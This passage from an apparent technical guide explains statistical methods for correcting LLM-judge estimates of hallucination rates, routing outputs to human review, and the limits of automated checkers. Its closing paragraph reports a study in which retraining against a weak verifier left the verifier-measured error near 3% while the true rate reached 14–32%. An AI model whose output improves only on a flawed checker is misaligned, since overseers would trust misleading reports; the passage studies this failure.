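Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the main ways to remove this bias. The oldest is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It rearranges the first section's formula for the flagged share to give the true rate:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.22 - 0.10}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.12}{0.70} \approx 17.1\%$$

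The denominator is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect flag and 0 for a useless one. Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the numerator. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, *J* would be 0.2, and a one-point error in the numerator would become a five-point error in the estimate. The formula can also give impossible estimates. If the flag marked only 8% of a new batch, the estimate would be −2.9%, which an evaluator would report as zero.

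Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. It measures how far the flag overcounts on the labelled answers and subtracts that amount from the flagged share of the unlabelled ones. The flag marked 41 of the 200 labelled answers, and people marked 30, so it overcounted by 11, or 5.5 points:

$$\text{rate} = 22.0\% - 5.5\% = 16.5\%$$

The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human result. The flag marked 20.5% of the labelled answers but 22% of the others, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly fewer hallucinations than the rest. The estimate therefore goes up by some fraction of that 1.5-point gap. With *h* for the share that people marked as hallucinated, *f<sub>L</sub>* and *f<sub>U</sub>* for the flagged shares of the labelled and unlabelled answers, and *λ* for the weight:

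$$\text{rate} = h + \lambda \, (f_U - f_L)$$

A weight of 0 leaves the human result unchanged by the flag, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Fiedler shows that a weight of 1/*J* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Here 1/*J* is 1.43, so the Rogan-Gladen estimate is the human result plus 1.43 times the gap.

The best weight depends on how much a flag changes the chance that an answer is hallucinated. In the labelled sample, 24 of the 41 flagged answers were hallucinated (58.5%), compared with 6 of the 159 others (3.8%). With *m* labelled and *n* unlabelled answers, Chen and colleagues' formula gives:

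$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{n}{n + m} \, \big[ P(\text{hallucinated} \mid \text{flagged}) - P(\text{hallucinated} \mid \text{not flagged}) \big] = 0.9 \times (0.585 - 0.038) \approx 0.49$$

Each extra flag is evidence of about 0.55 extra hallucinations. The factor of 0.9 lowers this weight slightly, to about 0.49, because the flagged share of the unlabelled answers is also uncertain. The estimate is 15.0% + 0.49 × 1.5%, or 15.7%.

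A direct count gives the same estimate. The flag marked 437 of the 2,000 answers. If 58.5% of these and 3.8% of the other 1,563 are hallucinated, the total is about 256 + 59 = 315 hallucinated answers, or 15.7%.

All the standard errors come from one formula, in which *C* is the covariance between the human label and the flag:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{h(1-h)}{m} + \lambda^2 f_L(1 - f_L) \left( \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m} \right) - \frac{2 \lambda C}{m}$$

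Here *C* is 24/200 − 0.15 × 0.205, or about 0.089. The last column of the table shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a flag.

| Method (invented data) | Weight | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 15.0% | 2.5 | 200 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.49 | 15.7% | 2.0 | 305 |
| PPI | 1 | 16.5% | 2.6 | 196 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.43 | 17.1% | 3.5 | 105 |

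Any weight between 0 and 0.99 would improve on the human labels alone, so ordinary PPI, which uses a weight of 1, does slightly worse than they do. Rogan-Gladen loses nearly half the value of the labels. Tuned PPI gives a modest but useful gain, with a 95% interval of 11.7% to 19.7%, compared with about 10% to 20% for the human labels alone.

The formula for the tuned estimate is exactly unbiased only if the weight doesn't depend on the human labels, but here the evaluator calculated the weight from the same 200 labels. The resulting bias is small and shrinks as the sample grows, but with 20 or 30 labels the evaluator would do better to take the weight from earlier data.

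Chen and colleagues ran simulations almost the same size as the refund example, with 2,000 outputs and about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. Their judges had sensitivities and specificities of 60–80%. The tuned intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones. Rogan-Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased with only 20 labels.

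PPI and its tuned version can use averages of the combined scores, so an evaluator doesn't have to turn each score into a flag first. Using a curve to convert each score into a probability of hallucination can make the estimate more precise still. Rogan-Gladen has no direct equivalent for continuous scores.

### When a correction beats the human labels alone

People who can label 200 answers to correct a flag could also just average those 200 labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when Rogan-Gladen is the better choice. With a large labelled sample and unlimited flagged outputs, it has the lower variance if:

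$$\frac{(1 - \text{rate}) \times \text{spec} \, (1 - \text{spec}) + \text{rate} \times \text{sens} \, (1 - \text{sens})}{J^2} \leq \text{rate} \, (1 - \text{rate})$$

For the refund assistant, the left side is 0.205 and the right side is 0.128, so Rogan-Gladen would do worse than the plain average no matter how many answers the flag covered.

The condition gets harder to meet as hallucinations get rarer. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half the outputs are hallucinated, 91% when the rate is 15%, and 97% when it is 3%. This is a problem because people most want to deploy systems with low hallucination rates.

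The paper also placed seven judges on this scale, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. None met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 (since replaced) came closer. On AlpacaEval, another test of general answer quality, the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it, so whether correction is worthwhile depends on the task as well as the judge. Checking an answer against a short policy is probably easier than predicting which answer a user will like, but the paper did not test hallucination detection.

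Tuned PPI has no such threshold. As the flag gets worse, the best weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. In theory it can't be worse than that estimate, although with a poor flag it will hardly be better.

Chen and colleagues' own test on Chatbot Arena shows how small the benefit can be. They estimated how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges (newer models have replaced all of these). For each pair, they used the human votes on a random tenth of the contests (41 to 49 votes). In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% intervals from the judges' raw verdicts never contained the true rate. The tuned intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27–0.30 wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76–0.96 wide, covering most of the possible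 range.

But by the standard formula, 41 to 49 votes alone give a 90% interval about 0.24–0.26 wide. The tuned correction fixed the judges' bias without making the result more precise than the votes alone. These judges could add little information because their *J* values were between 0.14 and 0.46.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues ask how much any correction could gain, however clever. They measure the gain as the factor by which a judge multiplies the value of the human labels. For yes-or-no verdicts, the largest possible factor depends only on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

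$$\text{largest gain} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The refund flag has a correlation of 0.62 with the labels, so it can make 200 labels worth at most 1.62 times as many, or about 324. The 1,800 unlabelled answers already make them worth about 305, so flagging a million more would add the equivalent of about 19 labels.

By their main theorem, *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

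The theorem's condition holds for a hallucination flag whenever the flag's precision is 50% or less. The flag's errors are its false alarms plus the hallucinations it missed, and the model's errors are the hallucinations the flag caught plus those it missed. Since the missed hallucinations count in both totals, the flag makes at least as many errors as the model exactly when its false alarms equal or outnumber its correct catches.

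The refund flag has 24 correct catches and 17 false alarms, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But the theorem does apply when the same flag is used on the better assistant from the first section, which hallucinates in only 3% of its answers. The flag's precision there is 20%, and the largest possible gain is about 1.15, well below two, so 200 labels would be worth at most 231.

The proof also assumes that:

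- people label a random sample of the outputs
- the judge agrees with people at least half the time
- the estimate has to be unbiased
- the estimator uses only the verdicts and the labels, without modelling which prompts are hard

It allows unlimited verdicts from the judge, so more computation offers no way round the limit.

When Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the gain rarely exceeded a factor of two. With yes-or-no verdicts, it did so only when the best models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased every gain, but the factor stayed below two when it judged Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. All of these models are long out of date. The earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues review rarely gained more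 than 50%, so the 53% gain in the refund example is somewhat optimistic.

A judge that makes fewer errors than the model can do better. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. A judge is most likely to make fewer errors when checking an answer is much easier than writing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised detector. Checking faithfulness to a short document may well be such a case, since the judge is given the evidence. A judge that has to check a stronger model's facts from memory probably won't make fewer errors than that model.

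### Labels from a different mix of answers

PPI and its tuned version need the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers whose hallucination rate the evaluator wants to estimate. Suppose the labels come from last year, when the assistant hallucinated in 30% of its answers, and the rate is now 15%. The flag still has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It marked 31% of last year's answers, which was one point too high, but it marks 20.5% of this year's, which is 5.5 points too high.

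| Method (invented data) | Estimate when the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|
| Last year's human labels | 30.0% |
| Tuned PPI | 23.5% |
| PPI | 19.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 15.0% |

The ranking of the methods has reversed. The tuned version is the most precise on a random sample because it relies heavily on the human average, so it also has the largest error when that average is out of date. Rogan-Gladen uses the old labels only to estimate the flag's error rates, which haven't changed in this example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers Rogan-Gladen for this reason and confirms the result in simulations where the labelled and unlabelled sets have different accuracy.

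This advantage depends on the flag's error rates staying stable. If the assistant now writes longer answers and the flag misses more errors in them, the Rogan-Gladen estimate will be wrong too. A fresh random sample is therefore safer when the evaluator can collect one. Labels gathered mainly from flagged answers cause a similar problem, unless the evaluator knows each answer's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly.

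### A flag that treats two systems differently

Correcting two assistants' hallucination rates with the flag's error rates on only one of them can rank the assistants in the wrong order. The first section's assistants A and B have true rates of 15% and 25%, but the flag marks 29% of A's answers and 27.5% of B's because it raises more false alarms on A. With B's error rates, Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 25% for B but gives 27.1% for A. A still looks worse than B, and the gap has grown from 1.5 points to 2.1 because the formula divides by *J*.

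Fiedler found a much larger version of this on the biology questions where raw verdicts had ranked Qwen 2.5 7B above Gemma 3 12B, although Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead under each method.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
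| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error 2.2 times as large for Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large for Gemma 4 31B, and its confidence intervals still excluded a tie. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence but gave intervals roughly 100 points wide. Only tuned PPI got the direction right, but its estimates were about three times too high. The judges were too weak on Gemma 3's answers, where *J* was 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers.

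Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. This check clearly revealed the problem in biology but missed it in maths, where the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero for both judges. Shared Rogan-Gladen still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points in maths, with intervals that excluded a tie, although the true gap was 0.3 points. Finding no clear difference in *J* is therefore weak evidence that sharing error rates is safe, especially when two systems are close.

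The refund evaluator's own estimate of *J* is 0.70, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.85, which is good enough for evaluating one assistant. To compare two, the evaluator should label a random sample of answers from each. If both assistants answered the same questions, the evaluator should calculate the interval by resampling questions, keeping the two answers to each question together.

### Labels used twice

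The evaluator needs human labels to fit the combined score's weights and threshold. If the same labels are then used to correct the hallucination rate, the flag will look more accurate on those labeled answers than it is on new ones, and the correction will be too small.

Suppose the true hallucination rate is 15%, and the flag has a specificity of 90% on the labels used to fit it but only 85% on new answers. The flag would mark about 24.8% of the unlabelled answers. PPI would still subtract the 5.5 points it measured on the labelled answers and estimate 19.3%. Rogan-Gladen would estimate 21.1%, and tuned PPI 17.1%. More unlabelled answers would make each wrong estimate look more certain.

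Setting some labels aside avoids the bias but makes the estimate less precise. The split in an earlier section leaves 126 of the 200 labels for building the score and 74 for the final check. With 74 labels, the tuned estimate has a standard error of about 3.3 points, larger than the 2.5 points from averaging all 200. An evaluator who only wants a rate would do better to skip the fitting.

Cross-fitting is a good compromise because it uses every label both to fit the score and to check flags, but never to check a flag from a score fitted on that label. The evaluator divides the labelled answers into five groups, fits the score on four, and uses it to flag likely hallucinations in the fifth group and the unlabelled answers. The evaluator then uses the fifth group's labels to correct the rate estimated from the flags, repeats this for each group, and averages the five corrected estimates.

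### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

With few labels, the estimated sensitivity and specificity can be far from their true values, which makes the estimated hallucination rate inaccurate too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) fits the hallucination rate and both error rates together, but restricts each error rate to a range that contains it with 75% probability, based on the labelled outputs.

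For the refund flag, the limits are about 70–86% for sensitivity and 8–13% for the share of sound answers it flags. The best unrestricted fit, 81% and 11%, is within both ranges, so the estimate is still 15.7%. The limits change the estimate only when the unrestricted fit falls outside them, which is more likely when labels are scarce.

Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, roughly the reduction expected from 10% more labels. A second version, which groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately, had an error up to 30% lower than that of the best existing method. The largest gains came with few labels. However, the method no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate. Its limits on the error rates come from the same labels as the rest of the estimate, so they add stability but no new information. If they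 exclude the true error rates, the estimate will be inaccurate.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Evaluators often label outputs in batches, check the confidence interval after each batch and stop when it is narrow enough. But an ordinary 95% interval is designed for a sample size chosen in advance, and checking it repeatedly gives it more chances to be wrong.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence sequence instead. This is a series of intervals, one after each output, with at least a 95% chance (or another chosen level) that they all contain the true rate. The evaluator can therefore stop at any point.

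Their method also lets the chance of human review vary between outputs. As each output arrives, a model predicts the human label from the judges' verdicts, and the system sends the output to a person with a known probability *π*. If *q* is the predicted probability of a hallucination, *R* is 1 if a person reviews the output and 0 if not, and *Y* is the human label, the basic calculation averages:

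$$q + \frac{R}{\pi} (Y - q)$$

Suppose an answer has a predicted hallucination probability of 0.2 and a one-in-four chance of review. Without a review, it contributes 0.2. If a reviewer finds a hallucination, it contributes 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4, and if the reviewer finds none, it contributes 0.2 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.6. These values can fall outside the range 0 to 1 because each reviewed answer also represents three similar answers that nobody reviewed. This weighting keeps the estimated rate correct on average.

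For the intervals to be valid, every output must have some chance of review, and the prediction for an output must use only labels collected before it. The second requirement prevents the double use of labels described above. Biased or badly calibrated judges do not make the intervals invalid, but the evaluator will need more labels.

On Chatbot Arena votes, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. However, letting the evaluator choose when to stop requires more labels. For a rate near 50%, an ordinary 95% interval of that width needs only about 385 randomly chosen labels if the evaluator fixes the number beforehand. The method therefore suits continuous monitoring better than a single estimate with a known budget.

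### How system cards report a rate

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. For the GPT-5 system card (2025), OpenAI used a model judge with web access to find false claims in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The chart of the results gives three numbers for each model. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the chart.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
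|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Reporting the number of correct claims is good practice because a model could lower its error rate by making fewer claims. gpt-5-main gave fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, so part of its improvement may come from making fewer claims overall. gpt-5-thinking made about two-thirds fewer errors than o3 and gave nearly as many correct claims.

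OpenAI checked the judge by having people assess claims the judge had extracted, and they agreed with its verdict on 75% of them. OpenAI then examined the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since people miss many errors in long answers, but it leaves no independent standard for correcting the hallucination rates.

We can't use the 75% figure to make a correction either, because it doesn't show how many of the disagreements were false alarms and how many were misses. The checked claims were also probably not a random sample of ordinary traffic. The judge marks only 5–13% of claims as false, so it could hardly disagree with people on 25% of them unless people marked many more as false.

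Even a small false-alarm rate would change the estimated improvement. If the judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% on both models (invented figures), the Rogan-Gladen correction would change o3's rate from 12.7% to 13.7% and gpt-5-thinking's from 4.5% to 3.2%. The reduction would grow from 65% to 77%, or to 94% if the specificity were 96%. The order of the two models is fairly safe if the judge treats them alike.

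Some tests avoid almost all judge errors by using questions with known short answers, which are comparatively easy to grade. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a walk-through of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (since replaced), the model answered 60.1% of one set of hard questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. If the rest were wrong, it gave wrong answers to 27% of all questions, or 31% of those it answered. Because the questions are deliberately hard, neither error rate estimates how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use.

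Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built. The same caution applies to hallucination rates. A developer could support a stronger claim in a system card by labelling a few hundred randomly chosen outputs from each model and publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, along with the corrected rate and its interval.

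## Choosing which outputs people review

Reviewing a random sample is the right way to estimate a hallucination rate, but it finds hallucinations slowly. About 15% of the refund assistant's answers are hallucinated, so a reviewer picking at random would read nearly six sound answers for each hallucinated one. Evaluators who want to catch errors therefore run quick checks on every output, run slower checks on the outputs that remain in doubt, and have people review whatever still looks wrong or uncertain.

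### What each threshold finds and misses

If hallucination rates for flagged and unflagged answers match those in the labelled sample, reviewers will find about 232 hallucinations in the 396 flagged answers and miss about 53 in the 1,404 unflagged answers, which nobody reads.

The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only six hallucinations among 159 unflagged answers in the sample. The 95% interval for that share is about 1.4% to 8%, so the number of hallucinations left could be anywhere from 20 to 110.

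Moving the threshold changes both numbers. Suppose the score behind the flag splits the answers into four bands (invented, but consistent with the totals above):

| Band | Hallucinated in the labelled sample | Unlabelled answers | Expected hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high risk (flagged) | 13 of 16 (81%) | 155 | 126 |
| High risk (flagged) | 11 of 25 (44%) | 241 | 106 |
| Low risk | 4 of 40 (10%) | 353 | 35 |
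| Very low risk | 2 of 119 (1.7%) | 1,051 | 18 |

Reviewing only the top band would take 155 reviews, find 126 hallucinations and miss 159. Adding the low-risk band to the current flag would take 749 reviews, find 267 and miss 18. The number of answers reviewers read per hallucination rises from about 1.2 in the top band to 2.3 in the next, 10 in the third and 60 in the fourth.

### Setting the threshold from costs

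It is worth reviewing an answer if the expected cost of leaving it alone is higher than the cost of reading it. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is hallucinated, *m* the cost of a missed hallucination and *r* the cost of a review, which is wasted if the answer turns out to be sound. The rule is then:

$$p \times m > r \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{r}{m}$$

If a review costs £2 and a missed hallucination costs £10, people should review every answer with a risk above 20%. If a miss costs £30, the threshold falls to 6.7%. The table shows the total cost of reviews and misses.

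| Bands reviewed (invented costs) | Reviews | Missed | Total if a miss costs £10 | Total if a miss costs £30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 155 | 159 | £1,900 | £5,080 |
| Very high and high | 396 | 53 | £1,322 | £2,382 |
| All but very low | 749 | 18 | £1,678 | £2,038 |
| All | 1,800 | 0 | £3,600 | £3,600 |

If a miss costs £10, reviewing only the outputs that the current flag selects is cheapest. At £30, it is cheapest to review the low-risk band as well. Reviewing everything makes sense only if a miss costs at least about £120. The rule works only with calibrated probabilities.

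These figures assume that reviewers recognise every hallucination they read. If they catch only a share *d* of them, the threshold becomes *r*/(*dm*). With *d* at one half and a miss costing £30, the threshold doubles to 13%, and the low-risk band is no longer worth reading. Reviewers may catch even fewer, since Cecil and Freedman's first-pass labellers caught only 21% of the errors in medical answers.

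Missed errors also differ in how much harm they do. For example, a wrong refund period probably does more harm than a wrong description of who checks the parcel. An evaluator with time for only 300 reviews should therefore choose the answers with the highest *p* × *m* rather than the highest *p*.

### Running cheap checks first

A sequence of checks in which each one passes only some outputs to the next is called a cascade. If check *i* costs *c<sub>i</sub>* per output and check *j* passes on a share *β<sub>j</sub>*, the average cost per output is:

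$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} \beta_j$$

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives this formula. In its example, the first check settled 57% of cases, and the cascade cost 72% as much as running every check on every output.

The savings are much larger when the last stage is a person. Suppose an entailment check costs £0.001, a strong judge £0.05 and a person £2 (invented figures). If the entailment check sends 40% of the answers to the judge, and the judge sends a quarter of those to a person, the average cost per answer is £0.001 + £0.02 + £0.20, or about £0.22. Human review accounts for about 90% of that. Running the judge on every answer would add only £0.03 per answer, and would save money overall if it cut the share that people review from 10% to 8%. Evaluators who employ reviewers should therefore be willing to run the judge on more answers.

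The weakness of a cascade is that later stages don't check answers that an earlier stage has cleared. If the first check clears 20% of the hallucinations, the cascade can't catch more than 80%, however good the reviewers are. A consistency score would be a poor first check for the refund assistant, since the answer with the wrong refund period scored 0.85. The first threshold should clear only answers that are very unlikely to be hallucinated, even if that sends many sound answers to the next stage.

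*Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang and Wang, 2025) shows how much time a fast check can save and what it can miss. It compares two methods, KnowHalu and HHEM, on questions and summaries from HaluEval. KnowHalu breaks a question into smaller queries, retrieves evidence and has a language model judge the answer. It ran on Starling-LM-7B, an old, small model. HHEM is a small classifier that scores how well one text supports another.

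| Method | Time for questions | Accuracy, questions | Accuracy, summaries | Hallucinated summaries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowHalu (plain-text evidence) | 8 h for queries, 3 h for judging | 76.9% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| HHEM | 10 min | 76.9% | 55.8% | 32.2% |

Zhang and Wang say this cut the time from 8 hours to 10 minutes, although KnowHalu took 11 hours in total. Skipping the queries saved most of that time. When they kept KnowHalu's queries and used HHEM only for the final judgment, the run still took more than 8 hours, and accuracy on questions fell to 73.7%.

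The faster method was no less accurate on questions but missed two-thirds of the hallucinated summaries. HHEM gave each summary a single score, so a false sentence among many true ones was easy to miss. Zhang and Wang report that scoring smaller segments caught more of these errors. On questions, a version of HHEM with an extra check for answers that don't address the question took an hour and raised accuracy to 82.2%, which was higher than the slowest method's accuracy.

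*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) proposes a filter that takes even less compute, scoring an output's tokens against a table of reference ranks. It is about 100,000 times faster than the detector it was compared with, but its AUROC is about 0.15 lower. On FRANK, a set of news summaries, sending 10% of cases to the slower detector kept most of that detector's accuracy. The paper recommends the filter only as a first pass because it is weak at detecting reasoning errors.

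A cascade can also choose a different detector for each output. Cherif trained a model to predict each answer's risk, then sent 40% of answers to a low-compute entailment classifier and 60% to methods that compare repeated answers. AUROC was about 0.05 lower than when using semantic entropy on every answer. An entailment-based method was the most accurate in that study, so risky answers may not have needed the methods that take more compute.

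### Choosing signals within a budget

An early approach picked one affordable set of signals for all outputs. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, calibrated about ten signals and combined them with logistic regression. They then looked for the subset *S* with the lowest loss *L* on labelled data whose total cost stayed within a budget *B*:

$$S^{*} = \arg\min_{S} \; L(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} c_i \leq B$$

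They measured cost in language-model calls. With so few signals, they could try every subset in 1.8 seconds.

On trivia answers from Mistral-7B, combining all the signals gave 85.9% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for the best single signal, SelfCheckGPT with ten extra answers. A subset of the signals using five calls matched SelfCheckGPT, but subsets using four or fewer reached only about 75%. On answers from Mixtral, SelfCheckGPT combined with the model's judgment of its own answer did as well with three calls as SelfCheckGPT alone did with nine. Newer models have long since replaced Mistral-7B and Mixtral.

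Two or three calls were enough to match the full combination on the other three datasets. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Valentin and colleagues could not use repeated answers there and could choose only from signals that take little compute. They also fitted the calibration to 80% of each dataset, or thousands of labels. With 200 labels, a search through every subset could easily pick one that did well by chance.

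In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) decide for each question whether to consult a second model. They draw ten answers from the model under test and measure how much the answers disagree. If disagreement is very low, they accept the answer, and if it is very high, they flag it. Otherwise, they draw ten answers from a second model and flag the original if the two models' answers don't support each other.

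Self-consistency seems to have little room for improvement, which is the reason to add a second model. Xue and colleagues trained a neural network on the agreement between repeated answers to estimate the best result any self-consistency method could achieve, and existing methods already came close. Adding a second model's answers raised this estimate, even when the second model was weaker.

With Llama-3-70B as the second model, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.10 on three sets of questions. Xue and colleagues had to consult it on 72–87% of questions to keep 95% of the gain, and on 40–49% to keep 70%. The savings over consulting it on every question are useful but modest, because a 70B model costs about ten times as much to run as a 7B one. Consulting it on half the questions still costs about five times as much as the original consistency check.

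The models were from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations, which have all since been replaced, and GPT-4 supplied the labels. The method also can't catch an error that the first model repeats every time, because it accepts answers with high agreement without checking them with the second model. This may be one reason the second model had to check so many questions.

The same problem affects repeated judge calls. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) give more calls to outputs whose scores vary most, which roughly halves the calls needed to reach a given worst-case error in the average score. But if a judge is consistently wrong about an output, its scores vary little and the output gets few extra calls.

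### Escalating with a guarantee

An evaluator may want a limit on how often the automated verdicts are wrong, with every other case going to people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, provide one. Their judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is at least *λ*, and they choose *λ* so that:

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

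This holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*, which allows for an unlucky labelled sample. The procedure for one judge is:

1. People label a random sample of outputs, usually 500 in the paper's tests.
2. The judge labels the same outputs and gives a confidence for each verdict.
3. Starting from a very strict threshold, the evaluator counts the confident verdicts and the disagreements with people, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
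4. The evaluator keeps lowering the threshold and stops at the last one before the limit exceeds *α*.

Suppose *α* and *δ* are both 0.10 and 200 verdicts are above the threshold. With 12 disagreements (6%), the upper limit is about 8.8% and the threshold passes. With 16 (8%), the limit is about 11% and the threshold fails, even though the observed rate is below 10%. Stricter targets require many more labels. With no disagreements, 22 confident verdicts are enough to guarantee 90% agreement, but 99% requires 230.

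Jung and colleagues used a cascade of three judge models, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, all of which are long out of date. Each judge passed a case on if its confidence was too low. The researchers measured confidence by prompting a judge several times with different examples of human choices and averaging the probabilities it gave.

On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, it gave a verdict on 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of runs, using GPT-4-turbo for only 17.5% of the verdicts. Taking GPT-4-turbo's own confidence at face value met the 90% target in 42% of runs and the 85% target in 0.1%. The guarantee therefore works as intended, but people would still have to judge 37–44% of the cases.

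The labelled sample must come from the same distribution as the outputs the judge will assess. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this by setting thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to other chatbots' answers. The target still held in more than 90% of runs, though coverage was slightly lower. Both sets of answers came from the same website, however, so a new subject or type of question could be a harder test.

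The procedure also relies on disagreement becoming more common as confidence falls. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that this pattern weakens when a judge has to choose the best of many answers. That matters less for a yes-or-no hallucination check, but an evaluator should plot disagreement against confidence before relying on the threshold.

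An agreement target can be much too easy to meet when hallucinations are rare. Jung and colleagues' judges chose the better of two responses, where neither choice is rare. But a judge that called all 1,404 unflagged answers sound would be right about 96% of the time. A guarantee of 95% agreement on these answers would allow 70 missed hallucinations, more than the 53 the evaluator already expects. A better target is a limit on the share of hallucinations among the answers that go out without review. The 200 labels can't support a strict limit, because finding 6 hallucinations in 159 unflagged answers gives an upper confidence bound of about 6.6% at the 90% level.

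*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a similar guarantee to factual questions. A judge model first assesses an answer without searching. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still too low, the case goes to people. The judges were small models that have since been replaced, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. When Qwen3-8B judged answers from another copy of itself with an allowed error rate of 20%, searching raised its coverage of Natural Questions from 7% to 82%.

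With an allowed error rate of 5%, no judge covered more than 21% of any dataset, or more than 2% of the two hardest. With a weak judge and a strict guarantee, people must therefore review nearly all the outputs. The proof covers only a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but Badshah and colleagues searched many pairs for the best one. They offer a stricter version that corrects for the search. When they repeated the web searches three months later, most of the top results had changed, but error rates stayed within their limits.

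### Why labels from flagged outputs mislead

Reviewing flagged answers produces a steady supply of human labels, but those labels alone can't establish the assistant's overall hallucination rate or the flag's sensitivity. Averaging the labels on the 396 flagged answers gives a hallucination rate of 58.6%, which applies only to flagged answers. Dividing the 232 hallucinations by all 1,800 answers gives 12.9%, which is too low because it counts every unreviewed answer as sound. The flag's sensitivity would appear to be 100% because reviewers never see the hallucinations it misses.

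Labels from flagged answers alone also distort the weights. Suppose a new judge catches 12 of the 24 hallucinations that the old flag caught in the labelled sample, and 5 of the 6 that the flag missed. On flagged answers, the judge looks mediocre because it catches only half of the hallucinations there, and those answers don't include the six that the flag missed. On the full sample, adding the judge would cut the misses from six to one. Flagged answers also tend to have low question-answering scores, so a regression fitted to them has little data on the high scores that most answers get. Treating unreviewed answers as sound is worse, because it trains the new score to repeat the old flag's misses.

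Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how misleading such a loop can be in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. Qwen2.5-7B answered maths problems, GPT-4o-mini checked the solutions without seeing the correct answers, and they retrained Qwen on corrected versions of the solutions the checker rejected. Retraining made Qwen worse, but the error rate according to the checker stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The gap is too large to dismiss, although it comes from a single training run with old models.

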